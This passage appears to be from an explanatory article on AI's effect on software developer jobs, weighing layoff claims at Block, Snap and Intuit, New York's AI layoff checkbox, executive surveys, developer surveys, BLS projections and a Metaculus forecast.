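Customers may always want a person to answer for the software they buy, but one person can answer for the work of many agents. If AI did everything else, employers would need far fewer developers unless customers ordered much more software. Seldo accepts this and assumes that demand for software is practically unlimited, citing the terrible websites of dentists and schools. Seldo writes that readers who doubt this assumption will probably think the profession is doomed.

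The lack of layoffs is also weaker evidence than Narayanan and Kapoor's title suggests. If five people left a profession of 100 each year and employers replaced only two of them, it would shrink to 70 people in ten years without any dismissals. Narayanan and Kapoor point to research showing that AI affects employment through slower hiring, and they accept that individual careers may be difficult even if demand for developers stays strong.

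### Layoffs blamed on AI

Employers have several times credited AI with job cuts that had other likely causes. Narayanan and Kapoor describe three well-known cases from 2026:

- **Block**, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs in February, and its founder said AI allowed smaller teams. The company had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was short of money. One of its data scientists had seen "very limited gains in productivity" from AI.
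- **Snap** cut about 1,000 jobs in April and mainly cited AI. An activist investor had been demanding lower costs, and 150 of the jobs were in its augmented reality division, whereas cuts caused by AI should have fallen on programmers throughout the company.
- **Intuit** cut 3,000 jobs in May. The press linked this to its new deals with AI companies, but its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI".

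Blaming layoffs on AI makes a chief executive sound more forward-looking than admitting to hiring too many people in 2021. In one survey, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it was received better than citing financial trouble. AI companies also benefit, because these announcements advertise what their products can supposedly do.

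Press releases probably overstate AI's role in layoffs, but official forms may understate it. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that report mass layoffs to tick a box if AI played a part. More than 160 companies filed in the first year and none ticked it. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had, for 46 of roughly 25,000 workers. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as strong evidence against AI layoffs, but a company has little to gain from ticking the box and might attract unwelcome attention from officials and reporters.

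Some employers have cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% said they had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they already used. If those answers are honest, people have lost their jobs because of forecasts that AI would replace them, whether or not it turns out to be able to do their work.

Finance chiefs surveyed privately expected modest job cuts. Angelo (2026), in *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year*, reports that 44% of 750 American finance chiefs planned some AI-related job cuts in 2026. Across the economy, the planned cuts came to about 502,000 jobs, or 0.4% of the total. That is about nine times the 55,000 or so layoffs that employers publicly attributed to AI in 2025, but some of the increase may only reflect greater frankness in private. Smaller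 companies planned to hire more technical staff, and larger ones planned to keep their numbers steady.

### What developers and forecasters expect

In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 64% of respondents said AI was no threat to their job, down from 68% a year earlier. Half of the AI experts in Pew's survey expected AI to reduce the number of software engineering jobs. Pride in their skills could make developers too confident, but the surveys also asked different questions, one about respondents' own jobs and the other about the number of jobs overall. Someone with ten years' experience can reasonably feel safe while expecting employers to hire fewer beginners. People who never got a first job are also less likely to answer a survey of developers.

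The Brookings review warns of a similar problem among researchers and journalists, which it calls "narrator's bias". They can now see how AI might do their own work, whereas a decade ago they wrote about factory robots that threatened other people's jobs. The review doesn't establish whether this makes them too gloomy, and it concludes that claims of harm to particular groups are still premature.

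In 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment of software developers and testers would grow by 15% between 2024 and 2034, while employment of computer programmers, a much smaller group, would fall by 6%. The Bureau has no product to sell, but its projections rely heavily on past trends, so they would be slow to reflect a sudden change in what AI can do.

In Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as software developers*, 57 participants are forecasting how the number of employed developers will compare with 2025. Their main arguments for a fall are that developers' high pay gives employers a strong reason to replace them and that software companies adopt AI quickly. Their main arguments against one are that cheaper software leads to more projects and that large occupations have historically changed slowly. Some also expect more developers to work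 for themselves, which they think would lower the count. The number of employed developers could therefore fall even if the number of people who make software for a living did not.
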